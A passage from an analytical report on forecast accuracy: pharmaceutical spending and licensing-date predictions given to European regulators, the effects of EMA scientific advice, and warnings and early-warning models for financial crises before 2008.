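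The analysts misjudged how fast the new hepatitis C drugs would spread. Most new medicines in Sweden spread gradually, and the analysts had generally forecast those well. Frisk, Aggefors and colleagues (2018), in *Introduction of the second-generation direct-acting antivirals (DAAs) in chronic hepatitis C*, explain why these drugs were different. Earlier treatments had severe side effects, while the new ones cured 96% of the Swedish patients whose results doctors recorded. Swedish law on communicable diseases made them free to patients. Doctors could prescribe them as soon as they were on sale, and the first national protocol limiting treatment to people with advanced liver damage came only in November 2014. Uptake was fastest in the region of Stockholm and Gotland. Frisk and colleagues attribute this to the region having more doctors who knew the drugs from clinical trials, and no regional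 cost controls beyond the protocol.

A careful forecaster could have known all of these facts in early 2014. Knowing how to weigh them was harder, because few earlier medicines had combined a cure, many waiting patients and no charge. The analysts had a year of experience by the next forecast, but they underestimated the spending again.

Dutch forecasters, by contrast, overestimated spending on the same drugs. Geenen, Boersma and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of budget impact estimations and impact on patient access*, compared the official Dutch estimates for four hepatitis C products with spending up to March 2018. The estimates totalled €510 million for the coverage the government eventually granted, but actual spending at list prices was €248 million.

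The Dutch estimates did not account for the timing of government decisions. For almost all of 2014, few Dutch patients could get sofosbuvir because the government had not yet agreed to pay for it, and the government then restricted the drug to the sickest patients. The forecasters also underestimated competition between the products. They expected one combination to take 35% of the market, but it took less than 10%. The Swedish and Dutch figures cover different periods, so the sizes of their errors are not comparable. The directions of the errors are comparable, and they reflect the rules on access, which let Swedish doctors prescribe from the start but made Dutch doctors wait.

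### Scotland: getting the price right but not the patients

Scotland's forecasts allow each part of the calculation to be checked separately. Since 2005, the Scottish Medicines Consortium, which advises the health service on new medicines, has published a yearly report called *Forward Look*, which forecasts the price and uptake of medicines still in development. *An Assessment Of The Accuracy Of Horizon Scanning Predictions Of Medicine Use* (Bennie, Dear and colleagues, 2013) compared *Forward Look*'s predictions for 28 medicines with what happened in their first year.

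The predicted yearly cost per patient was consistent with the actual cost for 11 of the 28 medicines, too low for 14 and too high for 3. Uptake was harder to predict. The predicted uptake was consistent with the actual figure for only 4 of the 22 medicines that the Consortium accepted for use.

The Consortium estimates uptake again when it issues its formal advice on a licensed medicine. More is known about the medicine by then, but this estimate was consistent for only 3 of the 22. It was less prone to overestimate than *Forward Look*. Bennie and colleagues published their results as a conference abstract and did not define "consistent", so the exact counts matter less than the difference between the results for price and uptake. The reasons they found for the errors included rival treatments, side effects, patients already receiving the drug in trials and later extensions of its licence.

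### Do people with money at stake forecast better?

Investment analysts have a strong interest in knowing how well a drug will sell. In a 2013 study for the consultancy McKinsey, Cha, Rifai and Sarraf tested analysts' forecasts, using 1,700 of them for 260 drugs launched between 2002 and 2011. They compared the consensus forecasts with each drug's actual peak annual sales. According to Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts*, the average gap was 71% a year before launch, 58% at launch and still 45% six years after launch. Forecasts for follow-on drugs were no better than those for the first drug of a kind, so a predecessor's sales history did not help.

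More than 60% of the forecasts were more than 40% too high or too low. Yet the median forecast was within 4% of the actual figure, according to the extracts in *Spread the wings of uncertainty*, an online post about the study. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out across a large portfolio, but that does little to help a hospital budgeting for one expensive drug. Analysts tended to underestimate cancer drugs, perhaps because those drugs later won approval for further uses, and to overestimate heart and nervous system drugs. L.E.K. Consulting later found that forecasts tended to be optimistic, with about half of the products launched over fifteen years falling more than 20% short of the consensus before launch.

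One reader of the post objected that these were "sell-side" analysts, who work for firms that sell shares and are not known for accuracy. The reader wanted to see the drug companies' internal projections. Nobody has published a large set of those, but companies have to give forecasts to the bodies that decide whether to pay for their medicines, and researchers have checked several sets of these forecasts.

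*Assessing the Accuracy of Sales Forecasts Submitted by Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kossmeier, Themanns and colleagues, 2021) covers 102 medicines in Austria. The median forecast was 33% too high over the first three years. For 56% of the medicines, the forecast was more than double or less than half of actual sales. As in Stockholm, accuracy did not improve over the ten years of applications. In Wales, companies overestimated the combined cost of 49 medicines by 41% in the first year and 62% in the third, according to *Estimated Versus Observed Expenditure Associated with Medicines* (Keeping, Deslandes and colleagues, 2019). Eleven of the 49 had no sales in their first year.

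A company applying for reimbursement has reasons to skew its numbers, so these forecasts may not show what it really expected. The Welsh forecasts still put the medicines in roughly the right order of cost, with a rank correlation between 0.61 and 0.72 (1 would be a perfect match). A payer could have used them to decide which medicines to watch, but not how much to budget.

Like the point forecasts, forecast ranges often missed actual spending. Lamrock, McCullagh and colleagues (2020), in *A retrospective analysis of budget impact models*, rebuilt 12 company models from Ireland, six of which had forecast too much and six too little. They ran each model 1,000 times, varying the inputs other than price by up to 20% either way. Actual spending fell between the lowest and highest results in only 14 of the 34 yearly comparisons. The true uncertainty about patient numbers and market share was evidently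 much wider than 20%.

Some forecasts are more accurate. Keeping and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis of medicines in England in which 70% of estimates were within 40% of actual costs, compared with 10 of 49 in Wales. The English analysis left out medicines with few eligible patients or variable doses, which are the hardest to forecast.

### Timing, speed and policy

The errors in these studies have three main sources. The first is the timing of patent expiries, rival launches and payers' decisions. The second is how quickly doctors take up a medicine once they can prescribe it. The third is policy, which can change spending quickly. In 2016, for example, Sweden suddenly abolished charges for children's medicines, which shifted costs from families to the regions. Linnér and colleagues found that changes in price and reimbursement were hard to identify more than a year ahead.

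A company knows its medicine's planned launch date and price before anyone else. It doesn't know when a competitor will launch, what the government will decide or whether doctors will prefer an old cancer drug. Better information from companies would therefore remove some of the error in cost forecasts, but probably not the largest part. In the hepatitis C case, the missing information was how Swedish doctors and patients would respond. Frisk and colleagues attribute the response to Swedish law and clinical experience.

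Forecasters have mostly adapted by revising more often. Linnér and colleagues advise payers to update a forecast as close as possible to the decision that depends on it. The Scottish Medicines Consortium's *Guidance on Horizon Scanning Process* (2024) schedules three updates a year to *Forward Look*, which now goes to health boards in confidence as a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet gives detailed figures for medicines likely to add more than £500,000 a year to costs or cause major service changes. Local planners can replace the national assumptions about patient numbers and speed of uptake with their own.

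## What medicine developers tell regulators in confidence, and how accurate it proved

The simplest way to learn when a medicine will arrive is to ask the company developing it. European and British bodies do this through several confidential channels. Some collect mainly scientific questions and others collect dates. The dates are easy to check by comparing them with when companies actually applied. A British scanning centre made this comparison for 123 medicines, and the EMA has made it for several years of applications.

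### Five channels

| Channel | Who uses it | When | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice | Any developer | Any stage, most often during phase III trials | Planned tests and trials |
| Innovation Task Force meeting | Companies, universities, research consortia | Early development | A new product, method or technology |
| Portfolio and technology meeting | Companies with large portfolios | Two calls for applications a year | The pipeline as a whole and the technologies behind it |
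| UK PharmaScan | Companies with medicines in development | Before launch | Entries on medicines in development |
| Letter of intent | Companies about to apply to the EMA | About 7 months before applying | The intended application date |

Scientific advice gives regulators the most detail about a single medicine. The company describes the tests and trials it plans and asks whether they would satisfy the regulator. It can do this at any stage and gets a written answer, according to *Regulatory pathways and guidelines for nanotechnology-enabled health products*. EMA's *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (2017) reports that 56% of the requests in 2016 concerned medicines in phase III and 27% concerned medicines in phase II. The answer covers only the plan, and *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice* explains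 that the agency does not judge trial results until the company applies for approval. The company lowers its risk of a late objection, and the regulator learns what kind of evidence to expect. Outsiders see little of this, and Prescrire International's *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018) argues that a public agency should instead set its standards in open, detailed guidelines.

Innovation Task Force meetings are earlier and less formal, free 90-minute brainstorming sessions in which a developer questions EMA staff and experts from national agencies. *Insights into Early Interactions on Innovative Developments with European Regulators* (Uster, Cordo' and colleagues, 2024) reviews the minutes of 62 meetings held in 2021 and 2022. Large companies attended 18 of them, small or medium-sized companies attended 19, and most of the rest were with research consortia and universities. The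 developers asked 275 questions, on subjects from 3D bioprinting to built-in "kill switches" for cell therapies. The experts gave usable initial guidance in 85% of their answers and referred the developer to another procedure in 22%. All four authors work at the EMA, and they did not check whether the guidance helped. The benefit to the agency is clearer, because it learns which specialists it will need and periodically reviews the meetings for new trends.

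A portfolio and technology meeting covers a company's whole pipeline. The company sends a briefing document four to six weeks ahead and gets preliminary views that do not count as regulatory guidance, according to EMA's *Portfolio and technology meetings*. The application form also asks for the company's opinion on subjects that interest regulators, whether or not the company wants to discuss them. The EMA uses these replies for horizon scanning and staff planning, and asks any company that declines to answer for a brief explanation. It pairs the meetings with a survey of companies' planned applications, as Cordò and colleagues describe. Among other benefits, the first round gave the agency a broad view of trends by type of disease to guide staffing, according to Tognana (2024) in *Portfolio & Technology Meetings*. Companies were generally satisfied but found it hard to supply relevant information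 a year in advance. The EMA has since split its yearly call into two.

UK PharmaScan is a database of medicines in development that the official British scanners use as one of their sources. The evidence on accuracy comes from the scanners' direct contact with companies, not from the database.

A letter of intent is different because other people start work based on it. The company names one of the EMA's monthly submission dates. The agency then appoints rapporteurs, the national experts who lead the assessment, and their agencies reserve staff for that date. Three months beforehand, the EMA emails the company to ask whether the date still holds. In return for giving notice, the company gets a named team it can meet before applying. Few regulators ask for as much notice. Franco's *Industry representatives' viewpoints on submission predictability* compares eight regulators. Britain's also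 requires seven months' notice, Japan's requests three months but does not require it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires none.

### What 123 company predictions were worth

Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, tested the predicted licensing dates companies had given in confidence to the scanning centre in Birmingham. Between 2009 and 2013, European regulators approved 194 new medicines and new uses of old ones that met the study's criteria, and the centre held a company prediction for 123 of them. If a company had revised its dates, the researchers used the last version the centre received before issuing its own report. A prediction counted as accurate if it named the right month or the month on either side.

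By that standard, 44% of the predicted application dates were accurate, but only 24% of the predicted approval dates were. The centre held both dates for 80 medicines, and the company got both right for only nine. Most of the inaccurate predictions were too early. For new medicines, these early predictions were off by an average of 8.6 months for the application and 10.4 months for the approval. The worst predictions were about six years too early.

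Approval dates are harder to predict because a company controls when it applies but not when the regulator decides. The law limits how long the EMA may spend assessing an application, but the limit excludes the time the company takes to answer the regulators' questions. In 2023 those pauses averaged 198 days, almost as long as the 204 days of assessment, according to the EMA's *Improving efficiency of approval process for new medicines in the EU*. To predict an approval date, a company has to guess how long it will need to answer questions it has not yet seen.

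One might expect the predictions to improve sharply as approval came closer. The paper's abstract gives that impression, since it puts the accuracy of predictions from the last two years before approval at 65.4%, or "16/26". This is a mistake. There were 26 accurate approval predictions in all, and the main text explains that 17 of those 26 came from the last two years. The right denominator is the 63 predictions that companies made in that period:

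| When the company predicted the approval date | Predictions | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years of approval | 63 | 17 | 27% |
| More than two years before | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| All | 108 | 26 | 24% |

The gap between 27% and 20% is smaller than its standard error of about 8 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that late information helps is stronger for application dates, because companies made their accurate predictions significantly closer to the application, a median of 17 months before it.

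Doos and colleagues also found that, among approval predictions that proved too early, the error grew with the time between prediction and approval. This is partly because companies do not predict dates in the past, so a prediction made ten months before approval can be at most ten months too early, while one made five years before can be up to five years too early. The correlation was 0.70 with every medicine included and 0.26 after the researchers removed three predictions made more than five years ahead.

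The study also overstates the companies' accuracy, because it includes only medicines that won approval. If a company told the centre to expect approval in 2011 and then abandoned the drug, the figures omit that prediction, although it was the worst kind of error for a health service. As a rough correction, suppose that one medicine in five never arrived, the same share as England's stopped topics. The 108 approval predictions would then be what remained of about 135, and the accurate share would fall from 24% to 19%.

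Accuracy to the month matters more to some users than others, and a hospital planning next year's budget can tolerate an error of two months. Doos and colleagues, some of whom worked for the centre, concluded that the centre's timing struck a reasonable balance between early notice and accuracy. They did not compare the companies' dates with estimates from public trial registries, which England's scanners now use when a company won't share information. The study therefore shows how accurate the confidential dates were, but not how much more accurate they were than public estimates.

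### Letters of intent against the calendar

The EMA has a more pressing need for accurate dates. Day (2022), in *Predictability on marketing authorisation submissions*, calls the one-year forecast critical for national agencies, which bid for new work according to what they already expect. The agency has compared the forecast with actual applications for several periods:

| Applications due in | Date of the forecast | On time | Late, but within the same year |
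|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | December 2020 | 46% | 21% |
| January to October 2022 | December 2021 | 31% | 32% |
| 2023 | December 2022 | 35% | 20% |
| Second half of 2023 | June 2023 | 48% | 13% |
| Second half of 2025 | June 2025 | 57% | 8% |

The 2022 figures come from Day (2022), *Network sustainability and update on CHMP AR revamp project*, and the half-year figures from EMA's *H2-25 MAAs pipeline monitoring exercise* (2026). The EMA (2024) presented the figures for 2021 and 2023 at a workshop with companies. It also gave a second figure for 2021, 37%, to compare with 32% in 2018, so the problem began before the pandemic.

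The percentages are calculated from different totals. In 2023 the EMA counted 112 applications, of which 39 arrived on time. But 18 of the 112 were "new entries", applications that had not been forecast. Without them, companies met 39 of 94 forecast dates, or 41%. The half-year forecasts were also easier to get right than the full-year ones, since they extended at most about seven months ahead instead of twelve. The fair comparison is between the two half-years, where the share arriving on time rose from 48% to 57%.

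Even that rise is uncertain. The EMA does not give the number of applications behind the half-year percentages. If each half-year had about 50, which fits the yearly total, a nine-point difference would have a standard error of about ten points.

The 2023 forecast was much better for the total than for individual medicines. The EMA expected 94 applications and received 80, an error of 15%. Of those 80, 39 arrived on time, 23 arrived late but within the year, and 18 had not been forecast. Missing and unexpected applications partly cancelled out, as the investment analysts' errors did. A finance department could have used the total to set a fairly accurate budget, but a national agency that reserved toxicologists for an application due in May would often have found that it had not arrived.

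In the second half of 2025, reliability held up for two months and then fell to its lowest point in September, only three months after companies had supplied the information. The age of the dates alone does not explain this low, because reliability should then have been lowest at the end of the year. September may have been a chance result, given how few applications arrive in a month.

Companies also gave little warning when plans changed, which leaves a regulator that reserves staff seven months ahead little time to adjust. They gave an average of 51 days' notice of a first delay (range 3 to 146) and 37 days' notice of a second. In more than 60% of cases the agency heard less than 60 days ahead, and only three companies gave more than 90 days' notice.

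Even confirmed dates sometimes changed. *Views & concerns from Member States* (Waxenecker and Landberg, 2024) describes a company that confirmed on 21 August 2023 that it would apply on 2 November. Twenty-three days later it moved the date to February 2024. It confirmed the February date in December, then postponed to June at the end of January. Each time, the national agency had to reassign its assessors.

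The share of applications that arrive on time differs between countries. Of 37 expected applications that Austria's agency had a role in assessing, 38% arrived on time and 22% were more than 200 days late. Sweden's agency expected 33 between June 2023 and June 2024, and 25 arrived as planned. Both samples are small, and the agencies may have counted differently. All seven of Sweden's late applications slipped more than once, so a first delay was a strong sign of another. In one extreme case, the EMA first expected a company's application in November 2019. The company changed the date ten times, by more than five years in total, and had still not applied when the EMA presented the case in September 2024.

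### Why the dates move, and what companies leave out

The EMA sorts the explanations it received in 2025 into four groups:

- clinical evidence, such as trial results that are not ready;
- manufacturing, such as supply problems or the timing of an inspection;
- regulatory and procedural matters, such as aligning the application with one to the FDA;
- business decisions, such as a shortage of staff or talks with a commercial partner.

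Most of the delays fell into the regulatory group. The agency accepts that advice regulators gave close to the date caused some of them, but thinks that companies' references to "internal delays" often reflect poor planning.

Industry representatives argue that perfect punctuality is impossible, and their best example is the event-driven trial. Such a trial ends when a set number of patients have died or relapsed, enough to compare the treatments, and nobody can schedule that date in advance. If a drug works better than expected, these events come more slowly, which can delay the application. Franco also lists slow recruitment of patients with rare diseases, problems at outside manufacturers, mergers, and extra studies that regulators request at a late stage. In its report on the workshop, the EMA (2024) replied that it understood the uncertainty but that companies' planning often seemed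 to rest on the best case. The optimism in the Birmingham data fits that complaint. If unpredictable events were the only problem, one would expect companies to plan for them with experience, and their forecast dates to be too late about as often as too early.

Companies sometimes knew more than they told the regulator. At the same workshop, Alexandra Oger of the European industry federation EFPIA described a first-of-its-kind medicine. The FDA was willing to consider an application based on a trial without a comparison group. The EMA advised that a randomised trial would be desirable, so for Europe the company decided to add a second use of the drug, which a large randomised trial was already testing. This made the application take longer to prepare. The company's letter to the EMA cited "internal reasons" without giving details. The agency emailed twice to check the date, and the company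 did not answer at first. Only a few of its people had seen the trial data, and they were still discussing what to do. The company applied in November, nine months after the date in its first letter.

The two problems in this case need different remedies. No confidential channel can reveal a trial result that does not yet exist, but a better one could have passed on the news that the regulator's advice had upset the timetable, which the company knew in November of the previous year. That advice also helped to make the forecast wrong, which is awkward for early dialogue, since advice can improve an application and still delay it.

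### Fees, lost assessors and persuasion

Until 2025 a company that missed its planned submission date faced few consequences. It might lose its rapporteurs, because a national agency could not keep a team free indefinitely, but the EMA reports that delays led to such changes in only 5 to 8% of applications over four years. In June 2022 the EMA was considering stronger measures, including bookable slots, appointing rapporteurs later and requiring companies to agree any new date with their rapporteurs first.

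The EMA tried persuasion first. In December 2022 it started writing to every company with an application due in 2023 to say it would track the date and to ask for a reason if the date changed. The letters had no meaningful effect in the first half of 2023, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Hopes New Requirement Will Make Companies Stick To Their Filing Plans*. In 2023, 56% of the companies that changed a date gave no justification. By late 2025 the share had fallen to 27%, though some explanations were still uninformative.

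Since January 2025, a company has also had to pay €4,200 each time it moves its application to a date more than 60 days from the one in its first letter of intent, whatever the reason. The fee is trivial beside the cost of developing a medicine. It gives companies some reason to get the first date right but none to keep it up to date. A company pays the same whether it warns the EMA six months ahead or one week ahead, and one that revises its date three times as its information improves can pay three times as much as one that keeps quiet and moves once.

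The rise in punctuality between 2023 and 2025 followed the fee, a workshop, new guidance, a longer form to accompany the letter of intent and another round of announced tracking. The data don't show what effect each had. Companies knew in both periods that the agency was tracking them, so they may normally be less punctual.

The EMA told companies in 2024 that it would be a great improvement if 60 to 70% of applications came on the promised date, and said it had found no link between poor punctuality and company size. The 57% is close to that goal but measures the shorter forecast. Current EU law does not give the agency the power to take stricter measures, and it is now looking to a new pharmaceutical law. In *Focus group on submission predictability*, Day (2026) reported in June that the joint group of regulators and companies would no longer meet actively and that no further monitoring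 was planned. Without monitoring, nobody will know whether the improvement lasts.

### Does early dialogue lead to better applications?

Early dialogue might still be worth having if it made medicines more likely to win approval. Agency staff examined this for 188 applications decided between 2004 and 2007, of which 73% succeeded. Taking scientific advice made no detectable difference. What mattered was whether the company's main trials followed the advice on three points: the main outcome measure, the comparison treatment and the statistical method. The reported odds ratios match these counts, which are a reconstruction:

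| | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took advice and followed it | 38 of 39 | 97% |
| Took no advice | 93 of 129 | 72% |
| Took advice and did not follow it | 6 of 20 | 30% |

The contrast is large, but only one application that followed advice failed, so the estimate of the advantage is extremely imprecise. Large companies succeeded more often and were also more likely to follow advice. After adjusting for company size in a regression on 148 applications, the EMA still found 9.6 times higher odds of success for those that followed advice, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 78.

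A later analysis by Hofer and colleagues, *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (2015), took in 118 products whose makers had all sought advice. The regulators had judged only 33% of the original plans acceptable. The outcome was available for 117 products:

| Original plan | What the company did | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Kept to it | 32 of 38 (84%) |
| Not acceptable | Changed it as advised | 43 of 50 (86%) |
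| Not acceptable | Did not change it as advised | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The middle row is the best evidence that advice helps, because companies that corrected a poor plan did as well as those whose plan was sound from the start.

There are still two reasons to doubt that the advice caused the whole difference. First, companies chose whether to follow it. One that believed in its drug and had money would accept a larger or stricter trial, while one with a weak drug or little cash might not, and would probably have done worse anyway. Second, the studies include only companies that submitted applications. If a company ran the stricter trial and the drug failed, it would usually not apply, so the studies would miss most companies that followed the advice and failed.

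The outcome is also less independent of the advice than it looks, because the committee that gives the advice later judges the application. A company that follows the advice meets the standard the committee will apply. That is useful to the company, but it doesn't show that patients got better medicines.

Cancer drugs allow a cruder check, because a fair number of companies once did without advice. Garsen, Steenhof and Zwiers (2021), in *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*, studied 96 applications decided between 2010 and 2019. Of the 18 without advice, 16 succeeded (89%), against 69 of the 78 with it (88%). Splitting their data by company size gives:

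| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized and large companies | 64 of 69 (93%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Small companies | 5 of 9 (56%) | 0 of 2 |

There is no sign that advice helped larger companies, but it may still be useful. Most of the drugs without advice belonged to an established class, where a company can copy the trials that worked for its predecessors. Companies seem to ask for advice when they are unsure how to proceed, which would make it look less effective than it is. Small companies may benefit more, but two failures out of two are too few to establish this. Garsen and colleagues, who work for a regulatory consultancy, recommend that small companies take advice and, above all, follow it.

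Industry representatives also expect earlier dialogue to make application dates more reliable. A simple test would be to compare the punctuality of companies that had early meetings with that of companies that had none, but neither of the EMA's monitoring exercises did this. A similar comparison of approvals with and without scientific advice is becoming impossible for cancer drugs, since 55 of about 60 recent applications in *Trends in oncology marketing applications in the European Union* had received advice.

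## Scanning the financial system for crises and new products

Nobody plans the date of a financial crisis, as a company plans when to apply for approval of a medicine, and no registry lists possible crises. Central banks and financial regulators therefore look for conditions that make a crisis more likely, such as rapidly growing debt, and try to judge how much damage one would do. They also talk to firms about new products, much as medicines agencies do. Economists have repeatedly tested the crisis warnings, especially against the crisis of 2007–08, but hardly anyone has tested whether talking to firms helps regulators anticipate problems.

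### The tools

A risk outlook is a regulator's list of the dangers it wants firms to prepare for. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks until 2013, published one every year to raise awareness of what it called priority risks, according to IAS Plus' *UK FSA risk outlook includes IFRSs* (2007).

A financial stability report covers the system as a whole. The Bank of England publishes one twice a year. *A new approach to assessing risks to financial stability* describes how, from July 2006, the Bank concentrated on a few key vulnerabilities and tried to assess each systematically. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in trouble, publishes its own stability report alongside its better-known *World Economic Outlook* and also reviews each country separately.

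Early-warning models are statistical. They turn figures such as credit growth into an estimated probability of crisis.

The Early Warning Exercise is the most secretive of these tools. The IMF has run it since 2009 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Twice a year, staff of the two organisations brief finance ministers and central bank governors on events that are unlikely but would be very damaging. The staff do not try to predict when a crisis will strike. The briefings are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with what happened later.

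### What the IMF told its members before 2008

The most thorough review of warnings before the crisis is the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The evaluators asked whether the IMF had identified the weaknesses that led to the crisis and told its members about them. They did not fault it for not foreseeing the crisis, its timing or its size.

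The IMF had identified many of the risks behind the 2008 financial crisis before it happened. Its stability reports mentioned that low interest rates were inflating asset prices, that credit risk was moving from banks to less regulated investors and that complex, indebted financial products were spreading. But they described these risks in general terms, gave no idea of their scale and placed them under reassuring headlines. The *World Economic Outlook* of April 2007 forecast continued strong growth and said that global risks had declined since September 2006.

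The IMF therefore failed mostly in how it ranked risks. It most stressed the danger that the large American trade deficit would cause a sudden fall in the dollar, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety.

Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, had come much closer in August 2005, when he warned at a conference that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and cause a full liquidity crisis, in which sound borrowers cannot get cash. The IMF put the speech on its website, but its later reports and work plans did not take up the argument. Most of the people the evaluators asked said colleagues had thought such an event improbable. Some thought other departments resented Rajan's move into their subject.

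The IMF also had a scan that worked, but used it on only some of its members. It started the Vulnerability Exercise for emerging markets in 2001. Using data as of September 2007, the exercise rated every emerging country that later asked for an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. That is a sensitivity of 100%, although "medium or high" is a loose standard. The exercise left out advanced economies, even though senior staff and board members suggested including them in 2003 and 2004. Some senior staff told the evaluators that informing those governments would have been uncomfortable. Crises are rarer in advanced economies, but *Anticipating the Next Crisis* (Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa, 2009) pointed out that history gave no reason to think them immune.

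The IMF largely relied on the American, British and euro-area authorities' own assessments of their banks, partly because it believed these were based on confidential data about individual institutions. Those authorities were confident, so the IMF was too. It repeatedly asked the United States to accept a full assessment of its financial system, and the United States declined. Such an assessment might not have helped much, since the IMF judged the outlook for Ireland's financial system to be positive when it assessed it in mid-2006.

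The IMF was no franker in private. Its board's confidential sessions on the world economy largely matched its public statements, and in July 2007 staff still expected strong global growth. Some board members dissented. Iceland's banks had grown from about 100% of national income in 2003 to almost 1,000%, and one member remarked that the country was working like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. In their 2007 report on Iceland, staff called its prospects "enviable". The IMF Independent Evaluation Office blamed groupthink, a general belief that large advanced economies were safe, and the fact that staff had little incentive to contradict the institution.

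### What British officials warned about

The Bank of England's lists are easier to mark because they are short. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2007) of April, published three months before markets seized up, named six vulnerabilities and described how each had changed since the previous July. It can now be set against events:

| Vulnerability | The Bank's judgement in April 2007 | What followed |
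|---|---|---|
| Investors accepting very low returns for risk | Risk up | Investors demanded much higher returns from July 2007 |
| High company debt | Risk up | The market for loans to heavily indebted companies largely closed in July 2007 |
| Distress at a large, complex bank | Impact slightly up | Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 |
| Failure of payment or trading systems | Impact slightly up | No major failure |
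| Global trade and capital imbalances | Probability slightly down | They shrank, but investors sought dollars |
| British household debt | Probability slightly up | Not a main source of the stress |

About half of the list came true, which is a good result for events this rare. The Bank was watching sixteen large banks, including Lehman Brothers and Royal Bank of Scotland. The British government had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland in October 2008.

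The Bank was much less accurate about severity. It opened the April report by calling the financial system "highly resilient". It discussed rising arrears on American subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) mainly as an illustration of what might go wrong in a more important market. The subprime losses then set off the crisis, because investors could not tell who held them. The Bank had also published only the direction in which each risk was moving. If a risk rose slightly from a level that the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2006) had called "remote", readers could not tell afterwards whether the estimate was wrong.

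In its October *Financial Stability Report* (2007), the Bank of England argued that it and others had flagged most of the ingredients of the crisis in advance, but that few had predicted how they would combine or with what force. That fairly describes the April list, but it is also a rather easy claim to make, since nearly every ingredient of a crisis will have appeared in somebody's report.

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, shows that some warnings needed little confidential information. The bank roughly tripled its market share in eight years and increasingly funded this growth by selling packages of its mortgages to investors. All of this was public. Credit rating agencies had described the bank's access to cash as a relative weakness, yet two of them raised its rating in the year before it failed. When investors stopped buying in 2007, the bank had to ask the authorities for emergency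 funds, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

In 2006, the FSA told firms to test how they would cope if liquidity suddenly dried up (MPA, *FSA 2006 Financial Risk Outlook*). After the run on Northern Rock, its chairman, Callum McCarthy, told MPs that the consequences of the credit crunch had been "nearly impossible" to predict. He also admitted that the FSA's stress tests had not included a general crisis in credit markets (*FSA under fire over Northern Rock*). The FSA had thus noticed the danger but had not applied its own warning to its work.

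The House of Commons Treasury Committee thought that firms had ignored the warnings. It proposed that the FSA and the Bank send each firm a short letter naming the two or three most important risks and ask it to confirm that its board had considered them (Hamilton, 2008, *UK Report on Financial Stability Targets FSA and Credit Rating Agencies*). Naming only two or three risks would also have committed officials to a ranking that others could check, an advantage the committee did not mention.

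### How an early-warning model works

Models give clearer predictions than reports. One of the most influential is Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's signals approach to predicting currency crises. Berg and Pattillo (1999) rebuilt it in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* to find out how much it would have helped someone in late 1996, just before the Asian crisis. The approach works in five steps.

1. Define a crisis. Each month, the modellers combine the fall in a country's currency with the fall in its foreign reserves. A crisis is a month in which this index exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations.
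2. Choose indicators. The original model has 15, including exports, bank deposits and share prices.
3. Set a threshold for each one. A threshold of 80 for credit growth, for example, means that the indicator gives a signal whenever credit growth is among the highest 20% of values for that country.
4. Pick the threshold with the best record. A signal counts as a hit if a crisis follows within 24 months, and as a false alarm if none does.
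5. Combine the indicators into one index, giving more weight to the better ones, and see how often each value of the index preceded a crisis in the past. That frequency is the predicted probability.

The fourth step uses the noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio}=\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{\text{sensitivity}}$$

A signal multiplies the odds of a crisis by the inverse of this ratio. The best indicator, an overvalued currency, had a ratio of 0.25, so its signal multiplied the odds by four. That would raise a usual 20% chance of a crisis within two years to 50%. Share prices had a ratio of 1.59, so their signals came more often before calm periods than before crises. Only eight of the 15 indicators had a ratio below 1.

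All of that describes how well the model fitted the past. Berg and Pattillo then set the thresholds with data up to April 1995 and applied them to the following months. The results depend on how high the predicted probability must be before anyone raises an alarm:

| | Alarm above 50% | Alarm above 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5 | 31 |
| Misses | 117 | 91 |
| False alarms | 1 | 52 |
| Correct rejections | 337 | 286 |
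| Sensitivity | 4% | 25% |
| Specificity | over 99% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value | 83% | 37% |

With the stricter rule, the model gave almost no alarms, but nearly all of them were correct. The looser rule caught 26 more pre-crisis months but gave 51 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a pre-crisis month is at least about twice as bad as a false alarm. A finance minister facing the collapse of a currency would probably accept the extra false alarms, but an investor who has to sell at every alarm might not.

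Even the looser rule was only a modest improvement on guessing. A crisis followed 37% of its alarms, compared with 27% of all months. A model that never gave an alarm would have classified more months correctly, 73% against 69%. There is also less evidence than the 460 months suggest, because they come from only 23 countries and months from the same country are much alike.

The model was better at ranking countries by the severity of their crises than at predicting when crises would happen. Its probabilities explained 28% of the variation in how severely countries suffered in 1997, but its forecasts specified timing no more precisely than a two-year window. The two rival models that Berg and Pattillo tested gave no useful forecasts.

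IMF staff tracked several such models in real time from 1999. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, reported mixed results. One model with a long horizon beat guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on another was unclear. Two private-sector models with short horizons generally did badly, although one might expect the near future to be easier to predict.

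Berg and Pattillo had already suggested why a model may fail on new data. Crises are few and possible indicators are many, so a researcher who tries enough combinations will find one that fits by luck. Governments also react to the indicators that preceded the last crisis, and if they prevent a crisis by acting on an alarm, the alarm can look false afterwards.

### Could any model have picked out the victims of 2008?

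Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, set an easier test that left out timing. They compared how badly 107 countries suffered in 2008, judging by changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates. They then tried to explain the differences using more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including house prices, bank regulation, trade deficits and foreign reserves.

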